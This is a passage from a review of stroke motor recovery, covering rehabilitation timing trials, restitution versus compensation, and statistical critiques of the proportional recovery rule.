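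Dromerick and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for a sensitive period in people, but it is weaker than that because it depends on differences between the groups, which are uncertain. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of about 2 to 12 points for the group that started at two to three months, and about −2 to 7 for the group that started after six months. These ranges overlap so much that the true benefit could be the same in both groups. The earlier EXCITE trial is another reason for caution. Therapists restrained patients' good hand to make them use the weak one, and patients treated more than a year after their stroke gained as much as those treated at three to nine months.

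Starting high-dose training very early can do harm. Dromerick and colleagues cite two trials, VECTORS and AVERT, in which patients who trained more intensively in the first days had worse outcomes. A successor trial, AVERT DOSE, compared four regimens in which physiotherapists trained patients in standing, walking and other movements within 48 hours of a stroke. Carvalho, Ellery and colleagues (2026) report in *First results of AVERT DOSE* that the trial included 1,000 patients at 50 hospitals and ended early when funding ran short. Their conference abstract gives no outcome figures, so it does not yet show which regimen is best.

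Byblow and colleagues' ESPRESSo trial tested a large dose of therapy, starting within the first two weeks. It offered 64 patients an extra 90 minutes with a therapist every weekday for three weeks, or 22.5 hours. Half the patients steered an animated dolphin with their weak arm, and the others practised everyday tasks such as dressing and cooking. The two groups recovered equally well. At three months, the ESPRESSo patients had done no better than earlier patients at the same hospital who had received only standard care, despite doing about three times as much active arm practice.

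Byblow concluded that biological repair dominates early recovery and that extra practice may not enhance it. That is plausible, but the randomised part of the trial compared two kinds of practice, so the conclusion about the amount of practice depends on a comparison with the earlier patients, who were not randomly assigned. Fatigue and other limits also kept patients from using all the available time. Even in the last week, those who kept to the schedule practised for only 50 to 66 per cent of the extra time.

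SMARTS2, an earlier trial of the same dolphin game, started about six weeks after stroke. Byblow and colleagues report that both of its intensive groups did better than a historical comparison group on measures of what the arm could do, but not clearly better on the Fugl-Meyer scale of impairment. This suggests that the extra practice made patients better at using the arm without removing more of the impairment.

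Lin, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dose, High-Intensity Stroke Rehabilitation*, call the usual doses of therapy "paltry" and argue that much larger ones produce large benefits. John Krakauer is an author of both this article and the ESPRESSo report, and the two are compatible if high doses work mainly after the first weeks. Patients usually practice far less than the rats could. The rats had 150 hours of access to the reaching apparatus, though they often slept through part of a session, while outpatients in the United States make an average of 12 purposeful movements in a therapy session. CPASS and ESPRESSo added similar amounts of therapy but had different results, and neither trial was large enough to show whether timing or the choice of patients explains the difference.

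### Is recovery a form of relearning?

Okabe and colleagues describe rehabilitation as relearning skills the patient had before the stroke. If spontaneous recovery is also relearning, more practice should speed it up, but there was little sign of that in the first weeks in the ESPRESSo trial. Quick learners should also recover quickly, which is almost impossible to check in patients because nobody measured how fast they learned the same task before their stroke.

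Rouiller compared the speed of learning with the speed of recovery in 13 macaques. His laboratory had recorded how the monkeys first learned the slotted-board task that Roux and colleagues used, and how they later recovered after a lesion of the M1 hand area. For each monkey, he divided the gain in pellets by the number of days it took, once for learning and once for recovery. The monkeys that had learned fastest tended to recover most slowly. One gained 0.41 pellets a day while learning but only 0.21 a day after the lesion, while another gained 0.05 a day while learning and 2 a day after the lesion. Fast learners also tended to regain a smaller share of their original score. Six of the monkeys later improved further after an experimental treatment, and again the faster learners tended to improve more slowly.

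Rouiller cautions that 13 animals is a small sample and that correlation does not show cause. The correlation also depends partly on the two fastest learners, which had the two largest lesions, at 69 and 113 cubic millimetres. In his published figures, the rank correlation between learning and recovery slopes is about −0.56 across all 13 monkeys, but about −0.27 without these two. Lesion size cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the monkey with the steepest recovery had the third-largest lesion.

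The slopes are also imperfect measures of ability. A monkey that is good at the task from the start has little to learn, so its learning slope is shallow. One of the 13 monkeys took 33 or 34 pellets in 30 seconds at the outset and showed no learning phase. A recovery slope can be steep because the animal soon stops improving, as in the monkey that gained 2 pellets a day but levelled off at 42 per cent of its former score.

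The results still show no sign that fast learners recover faster, which is evidence against the idea that recovery simply repeats the original learning. Rouiller proposes that M1 dominates when an intact monkey learns the task, whereas recovery relies more on premotor cortex and on pathways from the brainstem. Different mechanisms would explain why monkeys with steeper learning slopes do not have steeper recovery slopes, but not why their recovery slopes should be shallower. To explain that, he suggests that fast learning may leave the motor system more specialised and less flexible after a lesion, though he calls this idea speculative.

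## True restitution and behavioural compensation

Rouiller measured recovery in pellets gained per day. Most experiments on recovery use similar scores, such as counts of pellets taken, blocks moved or slips on a wire grid. A better score means that the animal or patient reaches the goal more often or faster, which can happen even if the old movement has not returned.

Suppose two stroke patients each drink from a cup almost an arm's length away. One raises the upper arm, straightens the elbow, grasps the cup and bends the elbow to bring it to the mouth. The other can hardly straighten her elbow, so she leans forward from the hips until her hand reaches the cup, grips it, and brings it to her mouth as she sits up. A therapist who records only whether each patient drank would give both the same score.

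Reaching a cup successfully does not show which joint movements brought the hand there, because countless combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same position. Three coordinates fix that position, but the arm has about seven joint angles between shoulder and wrist, and the trunk adds more. Similarly, different combinations of muscles can turn a joint by the same amount, and different neurons can drive the same muscle. Physiologists call this motor redundancy. *How deep is your recovery?* (Caronni, Amadei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this redundancy also lets patients compensate for an impairment.

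Most healthy people lean a little when they reach, so to call a lean compensation, researchers must compare it with the healthy range or, if they have films from before the injury, with the same individual's earlier reaches. They can also strap the trunk to the back of the chair to prevent leaning. The patient with the working elbow still reaches the cup. If the patient who leaned now fails, she needed the lean, but if she straightens her elbow and reaches the cup, leaning had become a habit.

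### Three levels of definition

Levin, Kleim and Wolf set out the most influential definitions in *What Do Motor "Recovery" and "Compensation" Mean in Patients Following Stroke?* (2009), separating three levels based on the World Health Organization's classification of functioning. Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues summarise the scheme in *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* (2024).

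| Level | Restitution | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | Tissue that had stopped working works again | Other brain regions do the work of the damaged one |
| Movement (body function) | The joints move in the same pattern as before | The person uses a different movement pattern |
| Task (activity) | The person uses the same limb as before | The person uses another limb or body part |

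The patient who leans holds the cup in her weak hand, so she shows restitution at the level of the task and compensation at the level of the movement. We cannot tell from her drinking whether restitution or compensation occurred in her nervous system.

An expert panel later agreed on definitions that focus on movement. Bernhardt, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *Agreed definitions and a shared vision for new standards in stroke recovery*, define behavioural restitution as a return towards more normal motor control of the impaired hand or foot, and compensation as achieving the goal in a new way. They hold that restitution requires neural repair, whereas compensation may require only learning. In their view, nearly every patient achieves some true recovery, but it is rarely complete.

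Murphy and Corbett (2009), in *Plasticity during stroke recovery*, wrote that true recovery is rarely observed. They required the exact movement and sensory patterns that existed before the stroke, while the panel counted a partial return, so the disagreement is largely about definitions. *Harnessing the power of neuroplasticity for intervention* sets an even stricter standard. Its example is a cat that loses a hind leg and becomes surprisingly agile on three. The cat has compensated, because true recovery would require a new leg, and by the same standard no adult recovers from an infarct.

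Caronni and colleagues divide the motor system into six layers: task performance, the path of the hand, the joints, the muscles, the neural circuits and the neurons. At the level of neurons, they regard all recovery from lasting damage as compensation by the surviving cells. Under this scheme, researchers should name the task, layer and variable they measured, and ask how far down these layers the recovery extends. For example, the path of the hand can recover because the trunk compensates for the elbow.

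This is clearer than asking whether a patient has "really" recovered, but Caronni and colleagues apply their own definition inconsistently. Recovery sometimes means any measurable improvement in a variable and sometimes a return to the normal range. A patient who gains ten degrees of elbow extension but remains far below normal has recovered only in the first sense. Their scheme also counts a patient who gets about in a wheelchair as having recovered locomotion but not walking, which can mislead unless everyone states the task.

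### Films of rats and monkeys

Ian Whishaw and his colleagues showed the value of filming by studying rats that reached through a slot for food. A healthy rat turns its paw palm down over the pellet, closes its digits and turns the paw again as it brings the food to its mouth. After damage to the motor cortex, rats could regain much of their success, but they rotated the paw poorly and compensated by turning the body. Nudo cites this work to support the view that much spontaneous recovery may be compensation.

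A second test can reveal a deficit that the first one missed. In *Enriched Rehabilitative Training Promotes Improved Forelimb Motor Function and Enhanced Dendritic Growth* (2001), Biernaskie and Corbett damaged the cortex and striatum of rats and, 15 days later, began giving some of them enriched housing and daily reaching practice. The trained rats improved by about 30 per cent at taking pellets from a small staircase, and they crossed a narrow beam as fast as uninjured rats and with no more slips. The researchers also filmed the rats from below as they reared up inside a clear cylinder. Both trained and untrained rats continued to brace themselves against the wall mainly with the good forelimb until the experiment ended.

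The pellet count was also flawed because injured rats often licked pellets off the top steps, and a licked pellet counted as much as one taken with the paw. Licking almost disappeared among the trained rats that regained use of the forelimb, so the count probably understated how much their reaching had improved. Their remaining deficit seemed to be partly one of touch, since they would close the paw on nothing and carry it to the mouth as if it held food.

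Even a measure of the movement can mislead. Most of Friel and Nudo's squirrel monkeys had changed their technique, although the falling number of finger movements per pellet looks like restitution. Practice can make a new grip as efficient as the old one, so researchers have to record which grip the animal uses as well as its efficiency.

### Reaching in patients

In *Compensatory Strategies for Reaching in Stroke* (2000), Cirstea and Levin tracked people's arm and trunk movements as they pointed at a target. The weaker patients leaned forward to make up for limited shoulder and elbow movement, while mildly affected patients moved more like healthy people.

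Many researchers have since reported the same pattern. De Andrade, Osawa and colleagues (2026), in *Task‐Based Mapping of Compensatory Strategies and Movement Kinematics After Stroke*, reviewed 44 motion-analysis studies of reaching, grasping and handling objects, with 853 patients at least three months after a stroke. Reduced elbow extension appeared in 25 of the studies and greater forward movement of the trunk in 15. These are counts of studies, so they do not give the proportion of patients who lean forward. The review also lists missing the target by a wider margin as a compensatory strategy, but this is better described as part of the impairment because it does not help the patient reach the target.

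Patients who seem to have recovered can still compensate or move clumsily. Thrane, Alt Murphy and Sunnerhagen (2018), in *Recovery of kinematic arm function in well-performing people with subacute stroke*, note that people with normal or near-normal clinical scores still move abnormally in some respects three months after the stroke. The systematic review *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* describes reaching movements that approach the healthy pattern but do not necessarily return to it, which amounts to partial restitution.

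If restitution and compensation are different processes, they may stop at different times. In *A Short and Distinct Time Window for Recovery of Arm Motor Control*, Cortes, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) followed 18 patients for a year after a stroke. The patients slid the hand to targets on a flat surface, in a set-up that required little strength and prevented them from compensating. The researchers then compared the whole path of the hand with the paths of healthy people. Control of the arm improved only until about the fifth week, while scores on the Fugl-Meyer scale and the Action Research Arm Test continued to rise.

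Cortes and colleagues point out that clinical scores rise when patients become stronger, so the later gains are not necessarily due to compensation. For example, a patient may lift a block in the sixth month that was too heavy in the second, without better control or a new technique.

A 2026 motion-capture study, *Hand Dominance Influences Motor Recovery Trajectories Following Stroke*, found a similar gap between clinical scores and measures of movement in 20 patients. Their scores on the Fugl-Meyer scale and the Action Research Arm Test rose until day 45, and the number of blocks they could move in a timed test rose until day 120. Most measures of the movement itself improved only between days 15 and 30. However, the smoothness of the reach improved again between days 60 and 120, which counts against a single early cut-off for all aspects of control. The groups were small enough to hide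 real gains, which may explain why patients whose weak hand was the non-dominant one showed no significant improvement on any of six movement measures.

*Benefits and Importance of Early Rehabilitation in Patients After Stroke* (2026) states that spontaneous recovery plateaus within the first ten weeks, but that patients can keep learning to compensate indefinitely. Late gains from therapy, like those in the EXCITE trial, are therefore compatible with an early sensitive period if they come from compensation or increased strength.

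### How to measure the quality of a movement

Such studies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Kwakkel, Van Wegen and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized measurement of quality of upper limb movement after stroke*, cite a review of 225 studies, which together used 151 different measures of arm movement. Their expert panel recommended four simple tests and one everyday task.

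In the reaching test, a strap holds the patient's trunk against a backrest and a device carries the weight of the forearm while the hand moves to targets 15 to 20 centimetres away. The other simple tests measure grip strength, pinch strength between thumb and index finger, and the ability to press with one finger while keeping the others still. Measuring the force of each finger lets researchers separate weakness from poor control. The everyday task is drinking from a cup. The trunk is left free for this task so that the patient can compensate and the cameras can record how. The panel asked for at least 15 repetitions of each movement, with tests at 1, 12 and 26 weeks, and preferably also at 4 and 8 weeks.

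Few clinics have the cameras for this. Sauerzopf and colleagues tested whether experienced therapists could judge compensation by eye. Twenty-two therapists watched videos of seven patients drinking, rated each part of the body from 0 to 100, and repeated the ratings two weeks later. They agreed fairly well about the reaching and drinking phases but poorly about smoothness and the coordination between joints. With so few patients, even the better figures were uncertain. Jose, Munoz-Novoa and Alt Murphy (2024), in *A reliable and valid assessment of upper limb movement quality after stroke*, tried a simpler scale with four grades for features such as trunk, elbow and grasp movements. Two therapists used it to rate 30 patients.

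### Clinical scales and hidden muscles

The usual clinical scales mix restitution with compensation. On the Action Research Arm Test, a patient can gain points by getting the object to its destination in an unusual way. The Fugl-Meyer scale comes closer to measuring restitution, since many of its items require particular joint movements, but strength also affects the score. Because neither scale isolates restitution or compensation, the inference from the SMARTS2 trial that extra practice improved use of the arm without reducing impairment is weaker. Measurement error is also large. According to *Movement Component Analysis of Reaching Strategies in Individuals With Stroke*, when different therapists do the rating, a patient's score must change by about 13 points on either scale to exceed it.

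Video can also make compensation look like restitution. For example, a patient whose triceps, the muscle that should extend the elbow, is barely active might swing her upper arm forward from the shoulder and let momentum and gravity straighten the elbow. The elbow would look normal on film, and a definition based on joint movement would count this as restitution. She would not meet the stricter definition in *Stroke Lesion Impact on Lower Limb Function*, which includes the ability to recruit enough of a muscle, to use it alone or with others as the task requires, and to coordinate it with opposing muscles.

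The stricter definition is better here because it predicts what she can do in other situations. If she has to push a door or reach slowly above her head, momentum no longer helps and her triceps weakness becomes obvious. Skin electrodes over the muscle would reveal it earlier. Caronni and colleagues cite work in which disorganised patterns of muscle activity gradually became more normal with treatment, so restitution at this level is possible, at least in part.

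### What it means to take over a function

These distinctions limit when researchers can say that another area "took over". If a scan shows more activity in the premotor cortex of the patient who leans, that area may be helping to move her trunk, as it did before the stroke. No area has taken over extending her elbow, because her elbow still does not extend. Kwakkel and colleagues argue that brain imaging can separate the neural changes behind restitution from those behind compensation only if researchers also measure movement quality.

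Silencing the area would be more informative but would not remove the ambiguity. If she could no longer drink, that would prove only that her present way of drinking depends on the area. Hoogewoud and colleagues' macaques also passed the comparison with intact animals, but even that does not show that the area had taken over the original movement. To show this, researchers would also need evidence that the same joints and muscles were again producing the movement, which pellet counts cannot provide.

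A successful takeover of this kind would be restitution in movement but compensation in the nervous system, so some writers call it recovery and others call it compensation. It is clearer to use "recovery" and "compensation" only for movements and to say separately which tissue controls them. Human Kinetics' *recovery and compensation in human movement* warns that recruiting other networks often impairs the behaviour they already served. Researchers who suspect that an area has taken over a function can therefore also test what that area did before. A decline in its earlier function would support their case, although an area with spare capacity might take on new work without any visible loss.

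## The proportional recovery rule and its statistical critics

A patient's Fugl-Meyer score can rise through restitution, compensation or greater strength, yet for about ten years many researchers thought that one simple equation described how far it would rise. The proportional recovery rule is the claim that within three to six months of a stroke, most patients regain about 70 per cent of the arm movement they lost. In points on the Fugl-Meyer scale,

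gain ≈ 0.7 × (66 − initial score).

A patient who scores 26 in the first days has lost 40 points, so the rule predicts a gain of 28 and an outcome of 54. A patient who starts at 56 has lost only 10 points and should gain 7, reaching 63. The more severely affected patient gains more but still ends up with the weaker arm.

Prabhakaran, Zarahn and colleagues (2008), in *Inter-individual Variability in the Capacity for Motor Recovery After Ischemic Stroke*, found this pattern while studying why recovery varies between patients. They scored 41 patients one to three days after a stroke and again three or six months later. Age, sex, the site and size of the infarct, the time between tests and the initial score together explained only 47 per cent of the variance in recovery. Some of the most severely affected patients recovered far less than the others. When the researchers excluded these outliers,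 the explained variance rose to 89 per cent, and each remaining patient's gain was close to 0.7 times the initial loss.

Kundert, Goldsmith and colleagues (2019) explain in *What the Proportional Recovery Rule Is (and Is Not)* that the equation came from a model that included age, the volume of damage below the cortex and the time between tests, as well as the initial score. The 89 per cent therefore does not show how well the initial score predicts recovery on its own. Prabhakaran and colleagues set the other three variables to their average values, which left a gain of 0.7 times the loss plus 0.4 points.

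Other researchers soon applied the rule to the leg, language and attention, and to rats. The table shows some of the patient results that Kundert and colleagues compared. The last column leaves out non-fitters, patients who recover much less than the rule predicts.

| Ability | Year of study | Patients | Non-fitters | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm movement | 2008 | 41 | 7 | 70 per cent |
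| Arm movement | 2015 | 211 | 65 | 85 per cent |
| Arm movement | 2017 | 157 | 21 | 63 per cent |
| Leg movement | 2018 | 202 | 27 | 64 per cent |
| Attention to one side of space | 2017 | 90 | 10 | 97 per cent |
| Language | 2010 | 21 | Not reported | 70 per cent |

These shares are too different to support a universal figure of 70 per cent, although the methods also differed. Kundert and colleagues recalculated the 85 per cent from a published graph, whereas the original report gave 78 per cent. Researchers were more impressed by how closely patients seemed to follow the rule. In the 2015 study, the predictions explained 94 per cent of the variance in recovery among the 146 patients who fitted it, a level that psychologists and neurologists almost never reach when predicting human behaviour.

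### Patients who do not fit the rule

Patients who don't fit the rule nearly always start with a severe impairment, but many others who start equally badly recover well. Veerbeek, Winters and colleagues (2018), in *Is the proportional recovery rule applicable to the lower limb*, scored leg movement in 202 patients on a scale from 0 to 34. Of the 78 who started at 13 or below, 51 recovered roughly as the rule predicts and 27 did not. Those 27 also didn't recover as predicted in the arm. Another 38 patients fit the rule for the leg but not for the arm, perhaps because more of the pathways from the brain to the spinal cord can serve the leg.

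The condition of the corticospinal tract separates fitters from non-fitters better than the initial score does. To test the tract, researchers deliver a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex through the scalp and record from a muscle in the weak arm. A response, called a motor evoked potential, shows that some fibres still carry signals from the cortex. Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, report that its presence or absence distinguished the two groups with 85 to 91 per cent accuracy. A brain scan that measured damage to the tract two weeks after the stroke classified 80 per cent of cases correctly.

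Patients without a motor-evoked potential can still recover well. Yen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for motor recovery in patients with hemiparesis*, tested patients about a week after a stroke. Among the 42 who scored 38 or less on the arm scale, those with a motor-evoked potential had regained 73 per cent of their loss after 90 days. Those without one had regained 49 per cent on average, but the standard deviation was 36 percentage points, so some of them recovered very well. Perhaps their corticospinal fibres had only temporarily stopped conducting, or other pathways had contributed to their recovery.

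Identifying non-fitters with a test in the first days after injury also avoids a circular argument. If researchers instead label patients as non-fitters because they recovered poorly, and then exclude them, the remaining patients will follow the rule more closely whether or not it is true.

### How subtraction can create a correlation

Two critiques of the rule appeared on 7 December 2018. In one, *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) argued that much of the evidence for the rule was a by-product of how researchers calculate recovery. Researchers calculate a patient's gain as the difference between the initial score and the outcome, then correlate the gain with the initial score. The initial score is therefore part of both quantities, which statisticians call mathematical coupling.

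Its effect follows from the definition of a correlation. Let *X* be the initial score, *Y* the outcome, *s*X and *s*Y their standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between them. The gain is *Y* − *X*. Its covariance with *X* is the covariance of *X* and *Y* minus the variance of *X*, or *r*·*s*X·*s*Y − *s*X². The variance of the gain is *s*X² + *s*Y² − 2*r*·*s*X·*s*Y. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of *X* and of the gain yields

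corr(*X*, *Y* − *X*) = (*r*·*s*Y − *s*X) / √(*s*X² + *s*Y² − 2*r*·*s*X·*s*Y).

A negative value means that patients who start lower tend to gain more.

If the initial score and the outcome are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and have the same standard deviation *s*, the correlation between initial score and change is −*s*/√(2*s*²), or about −0.71. This happens because, even if outcomes were assigned at random, a patient with a very low initial score would probably receive a higher outcome and appear to have gained a lot, while a patient with a very high initial score would probably appear to have got worse.

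The correlation becomes even stronger if outcomes vary less than initial scores. With *r* = 0, *s*X = 20 and *s*Y = 5, it is −20/√425, or −0.97. Squaring this gives 0.94, so the initial score appears to explain 94 per cent of the variance in recovery, even though it does not help predict how well a patient will end up.

The two statements are compatible because the share of variance a forecast explains depends on the total variance of the quantity being forecast. If the average outcome in this example is 58, the best forecast for every patient is an outcome of 58, with a typical error of 5 points. Forecasting a gain of 58 minus the initial score produces the same errors. But the gains have a variance of 425 and the outcomes a variance of 25, so an error variance of 25 is about 6% of the variance in gains and all of the variance in outcomes. Hope and colleagues call a correlation with recovery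 spurious when it is substantially stronger than the correlation with the outcome, because it makes patients' futures look more predictable than they are.

They found an example in the scores of 30 patients that Zarahn and colleagues published in 2011. Across all 30, the initial score correlated at 0.80 with the outcome and −0.49 with the gain. Without seven non-fitters, the correlation with the gain strengthened to −0.95, while the correlation with the outcome fell slightly, to 0.75. Leaving out these patients had made recovery look almost perfectly predictable, even though outcomes were no easier to predict.

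In other studies, the published figures did not establish how strongly initial scores correlated with outcomes. The language study reported a correlation of about −0.9 between initial score and gain, and its outcomes varied about half as much as its initial scores. By the formula, the correlation between initial score and outcome could have been either 0.78 or zero. In the rat study, it could have been above 0.95 or as low as 0.29.

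### What the ceiling does

Outcomes after stroke usually vary less than initial scores, partly because the Fugl-Meyer scale stops at 66. If every patient truly improved by 33 points, someone who started at 10 would reach 43, and someone who started at 30 would reach 63. Patients who started at 40 and 60 would both score 66. Their measured gains would be 26 and 6, so the patient with the milder stroke would seem to have recovered less.

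Hope and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 patients each, giving every patient the same underlying improvement and drawing the initial scores evenly from 0 to 65. In such a group, the scale's ceiling cuts the standard deviation of the scores from about 19 points at the start to about 11 at the end. The correlation between initial score and gain averaged −0.90, and it was still −0.88 after they shuffled the outcomes among the patients. A strong correlation therefore cannot show that patients regain a constant proportion of what they lost.

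True proportional recovery would also shrink the spread of scores. If everyone regained exactly 70 per cent of the loss, two patients who started 10 points apart would end up only 3 points apart. Both possibilities produce a correlation close to −1 between initial scores and gains, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. Hope and colleagues did not claim that the rule was false, but they found one group of 76 patients, including non-fitters, in which gains were almost unrelated to initial scores (a correlation of −0.05). This fits a constant gain better than a constant proportion.

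### Random recovery

The other critique of that day, Hawe, Scott and Dukelow's *Taking Proportional Out of Stroke Recovery* (2018), was more hostile. It simulated patients whose recovery was random, except that no score could fall or exceed the maximum of 66. A patient who had lost 40 points was equally likely to gain any amount from 0 to 40, so the average gain was 20. For patients who had lost 60, it was 30. The group therefore regained half of its loss, which looked like a proportional rule even though each patient's recovery was random.

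The simulated patients looked even more like real ones after a statistical procedure sorted them into two clusters. The procedure tended to put severe cases with small gains in one cluster, as if they were non-fitters. The patients in the other cluster then appeared to regain roughly 75 per cent of their loss. Lohse, Hawe and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical considerations for drawing conclusions about recovery*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations based on 373 pooled Fugl-Meyer scores. The limits of the scale can create an illusion of proportionality, and classifying patients after the fact can strengthen it.

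Hawe and colleagues also looked at real patients. According to Kundert and colleagues, nearly half had regained more than 80 per cent of their loss, and recovery varied widely around the predicted 70 per cent. They described the evidence for the rule as "too good to be true".

### Replies to the critics

Kundert and colleagues, who include John Krakauer, one of the originators of the rule, replied that it describes the average recovery of a group. An average can be correct even if it predicts individuals badly, and producing a similar pattern in a simulation does not prove that real patients recover at random. This defence is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than the early reports of near-perfect prediction encouraged. Their reanalysis also found that, in seven of the eleven data sets they could test, the size of the errors depended on the severity of the initial impairment. The usual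 regression summary hides this and can make forecasts for severely affected patients look more reliable than they are.

Chong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of coupling, one of which concerns patients' true scores, free of measurement error. If the gain is written as outcome minus initial score (*X*), the correlation between initial score and gain contains *X* twice, but this depends on the notation. If the same data are written with *Z* for the gain, that correlation is between *X* and *Z*. The outcome is then *X* + *Z*, so the correlation between initial score and outcome contains *X* twice instead.

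The stronger correlation with the gain also has an ordinary explanation. If patients regain a proportion *p* of the loss on average, each additional point at the start reduces the gain by *p* points and raises the outcome by 1 − *p* points. Under the 70 per cent rule, these effects are 0.7 and 0.3 points. The correlation with the gain is therefore stronger whenever *p* exceeds one half. Chong and colleagues are right that this is not an arithmetic error. However, they accept that readers may take a high explained variance to mean that prediction errors are small, which was Hope and colleagues' main concern.

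Coupling of measurement error distorts estimates of recovery because an error in the initial score also changes the calculated gain. Suppose a patient's true score is 26 on both occasions. If the therapist scores her at 22 the first time and 26 the second, she seems to have gained 4 points. If the first score is 30, she seems to have lost 4. Across many patients, such errors make those with low initial scores appear to gain more even if nobody has changed.

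Measurement error cannot account for correlations of −0.9 between initial score and recovery, and its effect on the Fugl-Meyer scale is probably small. If everyone had the same true gain, the typical error was 5 points and initial scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, error alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. Chong and colleagues simulated true scores from 0 to 100 and reached a correlation of about −0.5 only by adding an error to the initial score that also ranged over 100 points.

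Chong and colleagues are less convincing on ceiling effects. A patient who starts at 10 and does not get worse has 57 possible final scores, while one who starts at 60 has only seven. Since people rarely end up better than they were before the stroke, Chong and colleagues regard the bunching of scores near the top as a real feature of recovery. That is reasonable where the limit is the patient's former ability. But people who score 66 may still have impairments that the scale does not detect, in which case the limit comes from the test. If some bunching is inevitable in both cases, the resulting correlation is not a discovery. Chong and colleagues largely agree, since they call proportional recovery valid but not very interesting and see no need to demonstrate it again in new groups of patients.

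### Comparing the rule with its rivals

A better test is to compare the rule with other equations. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues did this in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (2022), using three sets of patients and excluding non-recoverers. They first found that the variance of scores fell to 39, 13 and 7 per cent of its initial value between the two tests. It would have stayed about the same if scores had only fluctuated at random. Canonical coupling therefore can't explain the fall, but either proportional recovery or a ceiling effect could.

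To decide between these explanations, they fitted each equation to a random 80 per cent of the patients, predicted the outcomes of the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A constant gain with a ceiling at 66 did worse than the other equations. The proportional rule seemed to do best in two of the data sets, and more flexible curves did not improve on it in the third. The rule explained between 35 and 56 per cent of the variance in outcomes, far less than the 80 or 90 per cent of the variance in gains that earlier studies had reported. Goldsmith and colleagues also showed that patients in the 2015 data formed more distinct clusters than random recovery would produce.

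The results apply only to people already classified as recoverers. In the 2015 data, the researchers had based that classification partly on the outcomes, so a doctor could not have used it at the bedside. The results also depend on the mix of patients. Goldsmith and colleagues discuss a large 2021 cohort in which more than half of the patients reached the maximum score. This looks more like a ceiling effect than the 70 per cent rule, but the researchers had excluded people without hand movement a week after the stroke, which removed many of the severe cases.

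Several of the researchers who made the comparison had helped to develop the rule, but some of its critics reached a similar ranking. Bonkhoff, Hope, Hawe and colleagues (2020) used Bayesian model comparison in *Bringing Proportional Recovery into Proportion*. They fitted several models and favoured those that best predicted outcomes for patients left out of the fitting. They reduced ceiling effects by including only patients with initial scores below 45. According to Goldsmith and colleagues, the rule was among the best models but explained only 21 per cent of the variance in outcomes. In a later analysis, Bonkhoff and colleagues found that patients with initial scores of 10 or below follow a different pattern from the rest.

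Mixture models allow recoverers to regain different proportions of their loss. They treat patients as belonging to several groups, and estimate how each group recovers and how likely each patient is to belong to it. In 2011 Zarahn and colleagues used such a model to divide patients into three groups of similar size, which regained 55, 81 and 93 per cent of their loss. These figures average 76 per cent, so an overall figure near 70 per cent may hide very different kinds of recovery. Kundert and colleagues caution that the groups might instead reflect uneven scatter around a single rule.

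Van der Vliet and colleagues extended this approach in 2020 with repeated measurements and curves that rise steeply and then level off. Repeated tests reduce the influence of any one faulty score and can show early that a patient is not recovering, but they do not remove the statistical problem. If a model gives each patient a starting level and a rate of improvement, the shuffled scores described earlier still produce a correlation of −0.71 between the two.

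Researchers still use the rule routinely. *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* (2025) describes the 70 per cent figure as extensively validated, which is too generous given these critiques. *Effect of Early Treatment of Spasticity After Stroke on Motor Recovery* (2025), a drug trial protocol, divides patients at an initial score of 11 to identify likely recoverers. This cutoff is convenient but misclassifies severely affected patients who will recover well. *Enhancing upper limb motor recovery prediction after acute stroke* (2026) uses the rule more suitably, as a simple benchmark for a new method based on recordings of brain activity. Even in that small study, 6 of the 23 patients tested soonest after the stroke were non-recoverers.

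### Predicting one patient

The outcome for the patient who starts at 26 remains uncertain. If her arm muscle responds to a magnetic pulse, Yen and colleagues' figures suggest an average gain of 29 points, close to the 28 that the rule predicts. But the standard deviation in their patients was 23 percentage points, or about 9 points for someone who has lost 40, so an outcome anywhere from 46 to 64 would be unremarkable. If the muscle does not respond, the average gain falls to about 20 points, and the corresponding range is roughly 31 to 60.

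Explained variance can make such forecasts seem more accurate than they are. A model that explains 21 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent compared with predicting the group average, and one that explains 56 per cent reduces it by about a third. Researchers planning a trial can use such forecasts to make sure that both groups start with similar prospects, but they are not precise enough to tell a patient whether she will type again.

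The rule also does not imply that therapy is useless. Hope and colleagues warned that if the initial score determined the outcome for nearly all patients who fit the rule, treatment could make little difference to them. But the rule's forecasts leave plenty of room for treatment to matter, though they do not show that it does. The ESPRESSo trial, in which extra practice did not improve on standard care, is more direct evidence about such practice than the rule is.

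### What a constant proportion would mean for takeover

If patients did regain a constant proportion of what they lost, theories of takeover would have to explain it. The simplest such theory is that a substitute area has a fixed capacity. If it could restore up to 33 points of arm movement, a patient who had lost 20 points would recover completely, while one who had lost 60 would regain 33, or 55 per cent. The proportion regained would fall as the loss grew, which is the pattern of a constant gain with a ceiling. Goldsmith and colleagues' comparison is therefore modest evidence against a substitute of this kind. If capacity differed between patients, recovery could follow many other patterns, including one that was proportional on average.

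Recovery from diaschisis could produce the rule without any takeover, but only if, in every patient, about 70 per cent of the initial impairment came from intact tissue that had temporarily stopped working and the rest from tissue that had died. Nobody has shown that this ratio is the same in small and large strokes. A reviewer of *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* objected that no data explained the neurobiological basis of the rule.

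The rule has also been reported for the leg, language and attention, which Veerbeek and colleagues take as a sign that one biological process drives recovery throughout the damaged hemisphere. If so, takeover by particular neighbouring areas would be less important, because these abilities depend on different circuits with different neighbours. But the proportion of function recovered ranged from 63 to 97 per cent, and tests with a maximum score tend to produce a correlation between initial impairment and recovery anyway. A shared process also fails to explain why 38 of Veerbeek and colleagues' patients recovered as expected in the leg but not in the arm.

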